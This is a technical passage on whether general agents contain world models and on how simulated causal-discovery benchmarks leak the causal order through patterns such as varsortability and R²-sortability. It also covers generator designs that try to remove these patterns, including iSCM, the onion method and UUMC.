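The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.3, and we want to estimate that probability. We offer a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. If it starts with a, it succeeds when at most k of its next 100 attempts at the transition work. If it starts with some other action b, it succeeds when more than k of them work. A perfect agent chooses b for small k and switches to a at k = 30, where getting 30 or fewer successes becomes more likely than getting more than 30. The estimate is then (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late.

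In the experiment, the environment had 20 states and five actions with random effects. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extraction still worked.

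These agents were built with an explicit model, which they used to plan, so the experiment confirms that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model develops one. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

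The theorem depends heavily on which goals the agent can handle. Choosing between "at most 30 successes" and "more than 30" almost amounts to estimating a probability, and an agent could be good at ordinary tasks but bad at such choices. Richens and colleagues note that the proof needs only a small set of these goals, and that other sets of tasks probably work too. They also prove that an agent concerned only with its next step need not contain a model, since its best choices are compatible with any value of a given transition probability. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about these probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

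The extracted model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, so it goes beyond passive prediction, but it does not cover causal relations between parts of the state that change at the same time. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a fan together. The probabilities are the same whether the current reaches the fan through the lamp or the lamp through the fan. An agent could use the button perfectly without knowing which, but would need to know to predict what happens if the lamp breaks. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Tom Everitt, under which an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A test of causal knowledge would therefore have to change the environment's mechanisms as well as the goals.

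Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only in part and to agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could pass by tossing a coin, which picks the better of two options half the time and so achieves at least half the best possible success rate. The guarantee is also weaker for random agents. With a transition probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 201, the error is at most 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that never chooses at random. Cifuentes also shows that a model can be extracted from agents that handle only goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than the original theorem assumes.

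### Hidden factors in realistic scenes

All these environments hand the network or agent a ready-made list of symbols or states, whereas in causal representation learning the method has to find the variables itself. The tests described earlier used simple scenes such as a single teapot. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, built more realistic ones with known causes. Their collection has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of 24 scenes:

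| Kind of scene | Number of scenes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | 4 | People with different poses and clothes in furnished rooms |
| Physical processes | 10 | A cylinder compressing a spring, balls colliding |
| Robots | 5 | A robot performing tasks indoors |
| Traffic | 5 | Vehicles in different cities and weather |

Each scene has between 3 and 129 hidden variables, whereas most earlier collections had ten or fewer. For each example, the program samples the variables in causal order, calculates some of them from physical laws, and passes the results to rendering software. Users can choose what a method receives besides the pictures, such as a record of interventions or a label for the setting, so they can meet its assumptions or break them on purpose.

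Chen and colleagues compared methods based on different principles, including cases where the methods' assumptions did not hold. They conclude that the methods remain difficult to apply in practice, especially to visually complex scenes, despite recent proofs that hidden factors are identifiable. Consistent with this, CITRIS scored high on rendered teapots but failed on a simple optical device.

Comparing learned factors with the true ones is a stricter test than prediction, because a network could predict the next frame perfectly while mixing several factors. But the physical scenes don't fully meet the assumptions behind the proofs. The basic version of TDRL, for example, assumes that every factor has its own noise. A falling ball's position has none, because it follows exactly from the ball's earlier position and speed, and the ball's mass never changes during a video. A low score in such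 a scene may therefore be due as much to the missing noise as to the realistic pictures.

Even a perfect match between learned and true factors does not test the causal links among them. Researchers could use the traffic scenes to test these links, since changing one vehicle's speed can cause an accident. They could make the same change in the learned factors and check whether the method predicts the accident.

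## How can a generator give away the answer?

A generator can leave an unintended clue to the causal graph in its data, and the best-known one is the variance of each variable. In the linear models that generators usually draw at random, effects tend to have higher variance than their causes, so sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance roughly recovers their causal order.

### Variance grows along the arrows

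Suppose that A causes B, and that B equals w times A plus other influences unrelated to A, such as noise. The coefficient w is the weight of the arrow. Then

Var(B) = w²Var(A) + Var(rest)

If w is above 1 or below −1, the first term alone exceeds Var(A). Many generators draw weights from −2 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2, and two thirds of these weights lie beyond ±1, so B has the larger variance with a probability of at least 2/3. B often has the larger variance with smaller weights too, because the rest of the sum adds to Var(B). If w is 0.8 and A has variance 1, a noise variance above 0.36 is enough. Reisach and colleagues calculate that the probability exceeds 0.93 if A has no causes and the program draws the standard deviation of each noise term uniformly between 0.5 and 2.

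These figures apply to two variables with no common cause and no second path between them. In whole graphs the pattern is usually stronger, because a variable accumulates variance from all its direct and indirect causes.

Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with a quantity they call varsortability:

varsortability = (paths that end at a higher variance + ½ × paths that end at an equal variance) / all paths

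A path follows the arrows from a variable to one of its direct or indirect effects, and paths of the same length between the same two variables count once. A varsortability of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, 0 means that it gives the reverse, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. For example, if the variables in the chain A → B → C have variances 4, 6 and 5, the paths from A to B and from A to C end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from, but the path from B to C does not, so varsortability is 2/3.

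Real causes need not behave like this. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target, but the dart's distance may well vary less than the player's, even when both are in centimetres.

### Sorting instead of learning

For their 2021 paper, Reisach and colleagues generated linear data from Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs with 10, 30 or 50 variables and two or four arrows per variable. The noise was normal, exponential or Gumbel (a skewed distribution), and each dataset had 1,000 rows. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every linear setting. It was lower in common nonlinear models, but still above 0.71.

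They then wrote a deliberately simple method. It sorts the variables by increasing variance and regresses each one on those before it, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient becomes an arrow in the causal graph. It does not test for independence or search through graphs.

The main comparison was with two methods that had performed remarkably well on such data, NOTEARS and GOLEM. NOTEARS, which *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018) introduced, replaces the search through graphs with smooth optimization. It looks for the matrix of weights W that minimizes the squared error of predicting each variable from the others, on the condition that

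h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

W ∘ W contains the squared weights, tr is the sum of the diagonal, and d is the number of variables. The exponential is a sum of powers of W ∘ W, and the k-th power has a positive number on its diagonal exactly when some route of k arrows leads from a variable back to itself. So h is zero only if the graph has no cycles. GOLEM replaces the plain squared error with a likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under a model. Its GOLEM-EV version assumes that all noise terms have equal variance, and its GOLEM-NV version does not.

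On the raw data, the sorting method did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV. The researchers then standardized the data, rescaling each variable to mean 0 and variance 1. This changes neither the causal graph nor the correlations, but it reduces varsortability to 0.5. The sorting method then ordered the variables at random, and NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV became far less accurate, failing to recover even the Markov equivalence class.

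*Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) reached the same result independently. NOTEARS tends to draw arrows towards variables with larger variances, and when the variances are roughly equal, the directions are partly random.

Sorting variables by variance also works on some nonlinear data. Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with a higher variance. On sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs, this gave an average structural intervention distance (SID, where lower is better) of 7.7, against 27.9 for a random order. On dense scale-free graphs, the averages were 7.6 and 59.5. Newer benchmarks can have the same weakness. On linear data from the toolkit by Ferdous and Gani, sorting by variance reaches an F1 score of 0.93.

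### Why squared error follows variance

The effect is easiest to see with two variables. If r is the correlation between A and B, a graph with A → B leaves a squared error of Var(A) + (1 − r²)Var(B), because nothing predicts A and A partly predicts B. The graph with B → A leaves Var(B) + (1 − r²)Var(A). The difference is r²(Var(A) − Var(B)), so the error is always lower when the arrow points to the variable with the larger variance.

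Suppose A has variance 1 and B is A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2 and r² is 0.5. The error for an arrow is the variance of the supposed cause plus the variance it leaves unexplained in the supposed effect. This is 1 + 1 = 2 for the correct arrow, from A to B, and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the reversed one. Recording A in units ten times smaller raises its variance to 100 and changes the errors to 101 and 52, so the reversed arrow now has the lower error. On standardized data, both arrows have an error of 1.5.

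Reisach and colleagues also examined the optimization, which starts with all weights at zero. In the same example, the first step raises the weights of A → B and B → A equally, because both depend on the covariance of A and B. When both weights equal w, the next step changes the weight of A → B in proportion to 1 − w and that of B → A in proportion to 1 − 2w. Beyond w = 0.5, the weight of the wrong arrow shrinks while that of the correct one keeps growing. The condition against cycles allows only one arrow to remain, and removing the one with the smaller weight increases the squared error less. After standardization, both changes are proportional to 0.71 − w, so neither direction gains an advantage.

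GOLEM-NV instead divides the push on each arrow by the variance still unexplained in the variable the arrow points to. At the start, this gives 1/2 for A → B and 1 for B → A, which favours the wrong direction. As expected from this, GOLEM-NV did better on standardized data than on raw data.

Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the first gradient steps are decisive. Their results suggest that these steps matter less than the squared error, since a search that adds one arrow at a time and uses no gradients also did well on raw data and badly on standardized data. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) provides similar evidence. When a likelihood replaced the squared error in NOTEARS, the results on graphs with ten variables no longer depended on the scale of the data.

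### A climate competition won by regression

Four simple algorithms that rank possible causal links by the size of regression coefficients won Causality 4 Climate, a competition held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. Entrants had to work out which variables influence which in time series that resembled weather and climate records. *Causal structure learning from time series* (Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning algorithms, which all regress present values on past values to get the coefficients. They came first in 18 of the 34 categories and a close second in another 13.

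Accuracy dropped considerably when the winners normalized the data or ranked arrows by t-statistics, which divide each coefficient by its standard error. In the example with A and B, regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 1, and regressing A on B gives 0.5. The t-statistics are the same in both directions because they depend only on the correlation and the number of observations, so they lose the information about direction.

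Weichwald and colleagues tested this idea on simulated linear models with 50 variables and no time dimension. Raw coefficients identified the true arrows better than t-statistics when all noise terms had the same variance. The two did about equally well when all variables had the same variance, and t-statistics did better when variance decreased along the causal order. These results make the explanation plausible, although the simulation is much simpler than the competition data. The winners don't recommend using raw data in general. Pressure readings from several places share a unit, so their relative sizes may be meaningful, but when variables have unrelated units, normalizing is still a reasonable first step.

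### What standardization leaves behind

Standardized data can still reveal the causal order. Consider again the chain in which every weight and every noise variance is 1, here with four variables, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, and variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours are

√(1/2) = 0.71, √(2/3) = 0.82, √(3/4) = 0.87

Standardization equalizes the variances but leaves the correlations alone, and these still rise along the arrows.

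The reversed chain is Markov equivalent to the original, so if the noise is normal, it could have produced the same data. On the raw scale, it would need weights of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5 and noise variances of 4, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5. A generator that sets every weight and noise variance to 1 never produces this model, so someone who knows those settings can rule it out, even though the data alone would not be enough.

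Generators with random weights leave a weaker version of the clue. Reisach and colleagues gave a simple rule standardized data from chains and asked it to choose between the two directions. The rule picks the direction in which the correlations tend to increase:

| Size of the weights | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 73% correct | 87% | 97% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 71% |
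| 0.1 to 0.9 | 56% | 57% | 56% |

Guessing an arrow's direction would be right half the time. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for graphs that have no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. If all noise variances are equal and every weight has an absolute value above 1, standardized data and the equivalence class together determine the direction of all but at most one arrow in each connected group that the equivalence class leaves open. The paper also proposes a way to standardize variables during generation that avoids giving away these directions.

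### Sorting by R²

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, turned the remaining clue into a second sorting method. Ideally one would sort by the share of each variable's variance that its parents explain, but calculating that requires the graph. They use the share that all the other variables together explain:

R² = 1 − Var(X − best prediction of X from all the other variables) / Var(X)

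R²-sortability has the same definition as varsortability, with R² in place of the variance. Changing the units of a variable does not affect it.

In the chain of four variables, the R² values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.75. The last value falls because X₄ has no effects in the chain to help predict it. Of the six paths, four end at a higher R², one at an equal R² and one at a lower R². The tie counts as half, so R²-sortability is 4.5/6 = 0.75. In a chain of ten variables built in the same way, it is 0.9.

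Longer chains make the pattern stronger if the average logarithm of the absolute weights is positive. Reisach and colleagues prove that the last variable's variance then grows without limit and its R² approaches 1. The condition holds for weights between 0.5 and 2, whose average logarithm is about 0.15. Standardizing such data shrinks the noise of late variables almost to nothing, so the noisy relationships the designer specified become nearly exact.

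For the main experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 models, half from Erdős–Rényi graphs and half from scale-free ones, each with 20 variables, about 40 arrows and normal noise. They standardized the data and compared the new sorting method with PC, which tests for conditional independence, and FGES, which searches for the graph with the best score. Such data determine only the graph's equivalence class, so the researchers helped PC and FGES by giving undetermined arrows the correct direction wherever possible.

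On Erdős–Rényi graphs, sorting by R² beat a random order whenever R²-sortability was above 0.5. When R²-sortability was close to 1, sorting by R² also beat PC and matched or beat FGES. On scale-free graphs, sorting by R² beat both algorithms in all but the least sortable models. The weights in this experiment were between 0.5 and 1, so their average logarithm was negative. Chains are therefore not the only thing that can make later variables more predictable, and having several parents can do so too.

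Choosing smaller weights can weaken the pattern, but average R²-sortability stayed above 0.5 for every range the researchers tried. Smaller weights also make the influence of distant causes hard to detect.

### Is varsortability the real explanation?

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute the explanation that Reisach and colleagues gave for the success of NOTEARS and GOLEM. They offer an example with perfect varsortability in which squared error still picks the wrong graph:

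A = N_A

B = 0.5A + N_B

C = A + 0.5B + N_C

The noise variances of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and their total variances are 0.5, 1.125 and 1.53. The squared error of the true graph is the sum of the noise variances, 2. Reversing the arrow between B and C lowers it to 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million observations each, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and an exhaustive search all returned this wrong graph, although sorting the variables by variance would have given the right order.

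Ng and colleagues prove that cases like this example occupy a region of positive size among the possible models with three or more variables, so the example does not depend on exact numbers. They also prove that squared error can favour the true graph when varsortability is low. In a chain of ten variables, this can happen with a varsortability of 0.2.

Their alternative explanation is that squared error is a reliable guide only if the noise variances are nearly equal. Standardization makes them very unequal because it divides each one by the total variance of its variable. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and a degree of 4, the noise variances were all equal before standardization, but afterward the largest was on average about 2,079 times the smallest. Experiments without standardization support this explanation. As the researchers increased the ratio of the largest noise variance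 to the smallest from 1 to 1,024, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV became less accurate, and so did two methods that search through graphs directly.

Ng and colleagues also tested GOLEM-NV on 50 variables with a varsortability of 0.97. Its graph needed about 120 corrections to match the true equivalence class, compared with one or two for PC and FGES and 50 for an empty graph. GOLEM-NV did well only when they started it from a good graph, such as the one FGES had found. They conclude that it often gets stuck in poor solutions.

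These results show that high varsortability does not guarantee success. They are weaker evidence against the 2021 paper, which explained good performance only for methods that assume equal noise and had already found that GOLEM-NV did poorly on raw data. The argument also relies on models chosen to make squared error fail, whereas the 2021 paper's claim was about the models that benchmarks usually sample.

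The two explanations also overlap. If all noise variances start out equal, the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance after standardization equals the ratio of the largest to the smallest total variance of the variables before it. The same build-up of variance therefore makes raw data sortable and leaves standardized data with very unequal noise variances.

Ormaniec and colleagues separated the effects of varsortability and noise variance by generating data with an average varsortability of 0.99 but different noise variances. NOTEARS did worse when the noise variances were as unequal as ordinary standardization makes them, so noise variance matters independently of varsortability. The reason NOTEARS succeeds is less important for judging benchmarks, because a method that only sorts variables by variance and runs regressions scores about as well on the same data.

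### Clues in the weights and the graph

Ng and colleagues point out that the size of the true weights can also give away the answer. Many studies delete every arrow whose estimated weight is below 0.3, and their generators never draw a true weight below 0.5. This threshold works partly because the researchers who set it know the generator. When Ng and colleagues halved the weights and used a million observations, a threshold of 0.3 made all the tested methods less accurate.

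The shape of the graph can also reveal the causal order. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, count each variable's relatives. These are the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of these affects. In a graph with the arrows A → C, B → C and C → D, the relatives of A are A, C and D, while C and D are related to all four variables. An effect has all the relatives of its causes, so the number never falls from cause to effect.

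Under faithfulness, a variable's relatives (its ancestors, its descendants, and any variables that share an ancestor with it) are exactly the variables that are statistically dependent on it. A method can estimate the number of relatives by counting the correlations that are clearly different from zero, then sort the variables by this count. Rescaling the data does not change the count. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, the count follows the causal order closely when there are between one and about five arrows per variable, a range that includes many published simulations. In a simple chain, the count is useless because every variable is related to every other.

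Unlike the correlations in the chain, this clue does not depend on how the program draws the weights. The researchers prove that if the count rises strictly along the causal order, the graph is the only member of its Markov equivalence class, so independences alone determine every arrow. Random graphs of this kind are unusually easy. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) compared FLOP, which finds an equivalence class, with DirectLiNGAM, which can find every arrow if the noise is not normal. Although the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, FLOP did better on random graphs with 50 variables, where few directions were left undetermined. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables, where FLOP could only guess the directions.

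Using a clue can be legitimate. The 2021 paper says that if variances carry information about causes, researchers should use it. Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has no shared standard for deciding which assumptions are acceptable. For example, researchers have long accepted equal noise variances as an assumption that makes a linear model identifiable, but changing the units of one variable breaks it just as easily as it breaks varsortability. Like Poinsot and colleagues, Kugler and colleagues want authors to state their assumptions openly and test what happens when they fail.

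## Can a generator be built that gives nothing away?

Researchers have proposed several ways to draw weights and noise without revealing the causal order. For simple graphs with linear equations and normal noise, the best methods succeed, and the data identify the graph only up to its Markov equivalence class. In denser graphs, every method leaves some pattern in the data, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

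None of these methods changes the graph, so the number of relatives each variable has remains a clue. Reisach and colleagues found that this clue tends to be strongest when R²-sortability is low.

### Rescaling the weights

In 2020, Joris Mooij and two co-authors drew weights between 0.5 and 1.5 in size, then divided the weights on each variable's incoming arrows by √(1 + the sum of their squares). This divisor is the standard deviation the variable would have if its parents were independent and had variance 1.

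Later descriptions of the method differ in how they treat the noise. According to Ormaniec and colleagues, the noise keeps a variance of 1. A chain whose weights all start at 1 then has variances of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so variance still rises along the arrows. Herman and colleagues describe the method as dividing the noise by the same number, which gives every variable in a chain a variance of 1. The formula then fails only if the parents are correlated. For example, if A causes C and both cause D, all with weights of 1, the variance of D is 1.47, or 0.53 if one of the weights into D is −1 instead. In random graphs, Herman and colleagues found that both variance and R² tend to fall along the causal order under this method.

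Chandler Squires and co-workers (2022) accounted for correlated parents by measuring the variance that the parents contribute, rescaling the weights to make this contribution exactly 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 0.5. Every variable with causes then has a variance of 1, half of it from noise. This removes varsortability, but Herman and colleagues found that R² falls along the causal order about as strongly as it rises in standard data.

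The equal split explains much of this. A variable with five causes and no effects has an R² of 0.5, because half of its variance is noise that appears nowhere else. If a variable instead has five effects and no causes, each effect is a separate noisy measurement of it, and together they explain 5/6 of its variance. Variables early in the order tend to have more effects, so their R² tends to be higher.

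### Standardizing each variable as it is generated

Ormaniec and colleagues standardize during generation instead of afterward. They call the result an internally standardized SCM, or iSCM. The program goes through the variables in causal order and does the following for each one:

1. It draws the noise.
2. It computes the variable from this noise and the standardized values of the parents.
3. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and passes only this standardized value on to the variable's effects.

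For linear models, the program can calculate the exact standard deviations from the weights. Otherwise it estimates them from the sample. An intervention replaces the equation in step 2 but keeps the means and standard deviations from the ordinary data, so its effect spreads to later variables.

In the chain of four variables where every weight and noise variance is 1, each variable after the first has a variance of 2 before step 3. Every pair of neighbours therefore has a correlation of 0.71, whereas in the ordinary chain the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.87. The R² values are 0.5, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5, and R²-sortability is 0.5 instead of 0.75.

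Ormaniec and colleagues prove that noise never vanishes in deep graphs. If no variable has more than m parents, no weight is larger than w in size, and all noise has variance σ², then

share of variance explained by the parents ≤ 1 − σ²/(m²w² + σ²)

With one parent, a weight of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the parent accounts for at most 80% of a variable's variance. In an ordinary chain with the same weights, the parent accounts for 80% of the variance of the second variable, 95% for the third and 99% for the fourth.

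Another theorem covers forests, which are graphs without loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. If the noise is normal and has the same variance everywhere, every graph in the Markov equivalence class has an iSCM with the same weights on the same connections that produces the same distribution of data. For example, take x₁ → x₂ → x₃ with weights of 1 and 2 and a noise variance of 1. The correlation across an arrow with weight w is w/√(w² + 1), which gives 0.71 and 0.89. Reversing both arrows leaves these correlations unchanged, so even someone who knows how the designer drew the weights cannot tell which way the chain runs.

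The theorem does not extend to graphs with loops. If A causes B and both cause C, with all weights equal to 1, then A and B have a correlation of 0.71, but each has a correlation of 0.81 with C. The equivalence class allows all six orders of the three variables, yet someone who knew the weights were 1 could tell that C comes last.

Published measurements of R²-sortability in iSCMs conflict. Ormaniec and colleagues report values close to 0.5, even when variables have up to 20 connections on average. Herman and colleagues find that R² falls along the causal order, more so in denser graphs, while Reisach and colleagues report high R²-sortability. Whether R² rises or falls along the order probably depends on which graphs and weights the researchers sample.

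### Sampling the correlations first

Andrews and Kummerfeld (2024), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, work the other way round. They draw a table of correlations that the graph allows and derive the weights and noise from it. Their method adapts an older one called the onion method, which builds a correlation table one layer at a time. It starts with the variables that have no causes, which are uncorrelated. For each further variable, the program

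1. draws a random point inside a ball of radius 1, with one dimension for each parent;
2. takes the point's squared distance from the centre as the share of variance that the parents explain, and makes the rest noise;
3. converts the point into weights, allowing for correlations among the parents, and adds the new variable's correlations to the table.

The method has no settings, so researchers cannot tune it to favour their own algorithm. Andrews and Kummerfeld present a proof that it samples uniformly from all the correlation tables the graph allows. They consider this the fairest test when nobody knows what real systems look like.

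The uniformity claim looks doubtful for graphs with missing arrows. If p is the total number of variables and i is the number already in the table, the share explained by k parents averages

k / (k + p − i + 1)

In a chain of ten variables, this is 9% for the first arrow and 33% for the last. But the chain and its reverse allow the same correlation tables, so uniform sampling would treat the two ends alike. The rising correlations are also a clue to the chain's direction. The rule is correct if every pair of variables has an arrow, because weak correlations among the early variables allow a wider range of correlations for the later ones.

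Andrews and Kummerfeld found that R² still increases somewhat along the causal order in data from their own generator. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 variables and ten connections each, the rank correlation between a variable's R² and its place in the order was 0.26, compared with 0.86 for the standard generator. The correlation was almost zero in graphs where a few variables have many effects, so they suggested that the graphs themselves produce some R²-sortability. Herman and colleagues found that R² rises slightly along the order in sparse graphs and falls slightly in dense ones.

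They also measured strongly reversed varsortability, which Andrews and Kummerfeld say cannot occur. The published algorithm gives every variable a variance of exactly 1, so the most likely explanation is a difference in implementation.

### Which patterns are realistic?

Ormaniec and colleagues treat these patterns mainly as defects to remove, as do Andrews and Kummerfeld, who add that whether real systems are R²-sortable is an empirical question. Herman and colleagues argue that researchers should first ask which patterns to expect in real data.

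Their main example is a chain X → Y → Z in which every weight and noise variance is 1, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. A scientist who never measured X would draw the graph Y → Z, which is an equally correct model of the same system. The variances of Y and Z would still be 2 and 3, but a standard generator would assign them variances of 1 and 2 from this graph. The number of ancestors a variable has in a model depends on which variables the scientist chose to include, so Herman and colleagues conclude that its variance should not depend on that number.

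By contrast, removing X changes the share of variance explained by a variable's parents only for Y. That share drops from 1/2 to zero because Y loses its only parent, while Z's share stays at 2/3 because its parent Y remains. Herman and colleagues therefore accept generators in which this share depends on the number of parents but not on more distant ancestors.

The example does not by itself show that variance is unrelated to causal order. Leaving out a variable never changes the variances of the others, so Z still varies more than Y after X is left out. The argument also needs the premise, which Herman and colleagues defend, that no model includes the first cause. If the chain had begun a thousand steps before X, the variances would be 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003, and no sample of ordinary size would reveal the order. The steep rise in standard data appears only near the start of such a chain.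 Measuring Y in smaller units can also make its variance larger than Z's.

Leaving out a variable with two or more effects would create a hidden common cause, so the simple version of the argument applies only to variables with at most one effect.

Herman and colleagues also ask what should happen when something changes elsewhere in the system. Suppose Z → X₁ → Y ← X₂, again with weights and noise variances of 1. The variance of Y is 4, and its parents explain 75% of it. Changing the equation for X₂ so that Z lowers it, while keeping its variance at 1, makes the two parents of Y negatively correlated. The variance of Y drops to 2.59, and the explained share drops to 61%. The equation for Y has not changed. After standardization, its weights and noise are all larger than before the change by the same factor, so their ratios to one another stay the same. An equal split would hold the explained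 share at 50% and change those ratios.

### The UUMC method

From these examples, Herman and colleagues derive three requirements for a generator:

- It is unitless if every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the graph.
- It is Markov-consistent if any two variables with the same number of parents draw their weights and noise from the same distribution, apart from a common scale factor, wherever they are in whatever graph.
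- It is unrestricted if the ratio between the variance from one parent and the variance from noise can take any positive value.

The iSCM has been classified as Markov-consistent but neither unrestricted nor unitless. It was judged not unrestricted because its usual weights make each arrow between 0.5 and 2 times as strong as the noise, but a designer could draw the weights from a wider range. It was judged not unitless because it standardizes with sample statistics, but this does not apply when the program calculates the exact values.

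Their own method, UUMC (for unitless, unrestricted and Markov-consistent), handles a variable with d parents as follows:

1. Draw one normally distributed number for each parent, and divide them all by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a random direction.
2. Draw a number between 0 and 1 uniformly, take its d-th root, and call the result r. Multiply the direction by r to get provisional weights.
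3. Set the provisional noise variance to 1 − r².
4. Calculate the variable's variance from these values and the correlations among its parents. Divide the weights and the noise's standard deviation by the square root of this variance.
5. Calculate the new variable's correlations with all earlier ones.

Suppose two parents have a correlation of 0.5, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and r is 0.8. The provisional weights are 0.48 and 0.64, with a noise variance of 0.36. The parents' positive correlation raises the total variance to 1.31. After step 4, the weights are 0.42 and 0.56, and noise makes up 28% of the variance.

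Before step 4, the noise share of a variable with d parents averages 2/(d + 2), which is 67% for one parent, 50% for two and 20% for eight. The number of more distant ancestors does not affect this average. In a chain, the correlation across every arrow is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The onion method uses this distribution only for the last arrow, and the correlations across earlier arrows are weaker.

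### Common causes and common effects

In random graphs, UUMC data show no varsortability on average, but R² tends to fall along the causal order. Herman and colleagues argue that this is realistic. No neighbour of a common effect carries information about its noise, so its R² cannot exceed the share of its variance that its causes explain. Each effect of a common cause carries information about that cause, and the effects' independent noise partly averages out, so with enough effects the cause's R² can come arbitrarily close to 1.

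How the two compare with only two neighbours depends on how the generator draws the weights. The formulas for the methods above give these values of R²:

| Weights and noise | Common effect of two causes | Common cause of two effects |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.6 across each arrow | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Equal split between parents and noise | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| iSCM with weights of 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
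| UUMC, on average | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Common causes are therefore not always easier to predict than common effects. If every arrow has the same correlation, the common effect is easier to predict, because its two causes are independent and supply separate information. In an iSCM whose graph is a forest and whose noise variances are equal, a variable's R² depends only on the weights of its own arrows, not their direction. Herman and colleagues are right that a common cause with many effects can be predicted almost perfectly, while prediction of a common effect is limited by its own noise. But real data would show falling R² only if real arrows have strengths like those UUMC draws, and their argument does not establish that.

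In UUMC data, R² mainly reflects how many neighbours a variable has, so it is a poor guide to causal order. Herman and colleagues mention two real time series with known causes, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device. The two series have sortability values at opposite extremes, so a generator that always produced the same pattern would fit at most one of them.

### How the rankings change

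Herman and colleagues ran several algorithms on data from all these generators, using 100 models with ten variables and 500 rows each. Besides PC and NOTEARS, they tested GES (greedy equivalence search), which has a faster version called FGES, and BOSS (best order score search), which scores different orderings of the variables. The table combines these results with the patterns they measured separately on graphs with 20 variables.

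| Generator | Variance along the causal order | R² along the causal order | F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rises strongly | Rises strongly | NOTEARS best, BOSS close behind |
| Mooij's rescaling | Falls | Falls | NOTEARS drops sharply, BOSS leads |
| Squires's equal split | No trend | Falls strongly | BOSS leads, PC and NOTEARS do better than on other repaired data |
| iSCM | No trend | Falls mildly | BOSS leads |
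| Onion method | Falls strongly (disputed) | Rises slightly or falls slightly, depending on density | NOTEARS drops furthest |
| UUMC | No trend | Falls mildly | BOSS leads by much less, PC slightly better than on iSCM data |

GES's score changed little among the repaired generators. The F1 score used here mishandles equivalence classes, which lowers PC's score on every generator, so comparing PC's scores across generators is more reliable than comparing PC with the other algorithms.

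iSCM and UUMC data have similar sortability, but BOSS does notably worse on UUMC. Herman and colleagues take this as evidence that other design choices, such as the allowed ratio between weights and noise, also affect the ranking. UUMC produces many very weak arrows, which may be part of the reason BOSS does worse on it.

Ormaniec and colleagues give figures for larger graphs. They generated linear data with weights between 0.5 and 2 and tuned each algorithm separately for each kind of data. These are the median F1 scores on the 20 datasets used for tuning:

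| Data | NOTEARS, 20 variables | PC, 20 variables | NOTEARS, 100 variables | PC, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Standardized afterward | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| iSCM | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

NOTEARS easily beats PC on raw data but loses to it on data standardized afterward and on data standardized internally (iSCM). PC does best on iSCM data, probably because ordinary models contain variables that are almost copies of their parents. If B is nearly a copy of A, then B adds almost no information about C once A is known, and an independence test may miss the arrow from B to C. With weights between 0.3 and 0.8 and 100 variables, both algorithms scored nearly the same under either kind of standardization, so the choice between them matters much less when the weights are small.

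Andrews and Kummerfeld found a similar reversal with DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS, which did much worse on the usual simulated data once they standardized it. They also blame the common practice of deleting arrows with estimated weights below 0.3. After standardization, more than half of the true arrows had weights below that threshold in every generator they tested, so they lowered it to 0.1.

### Time series

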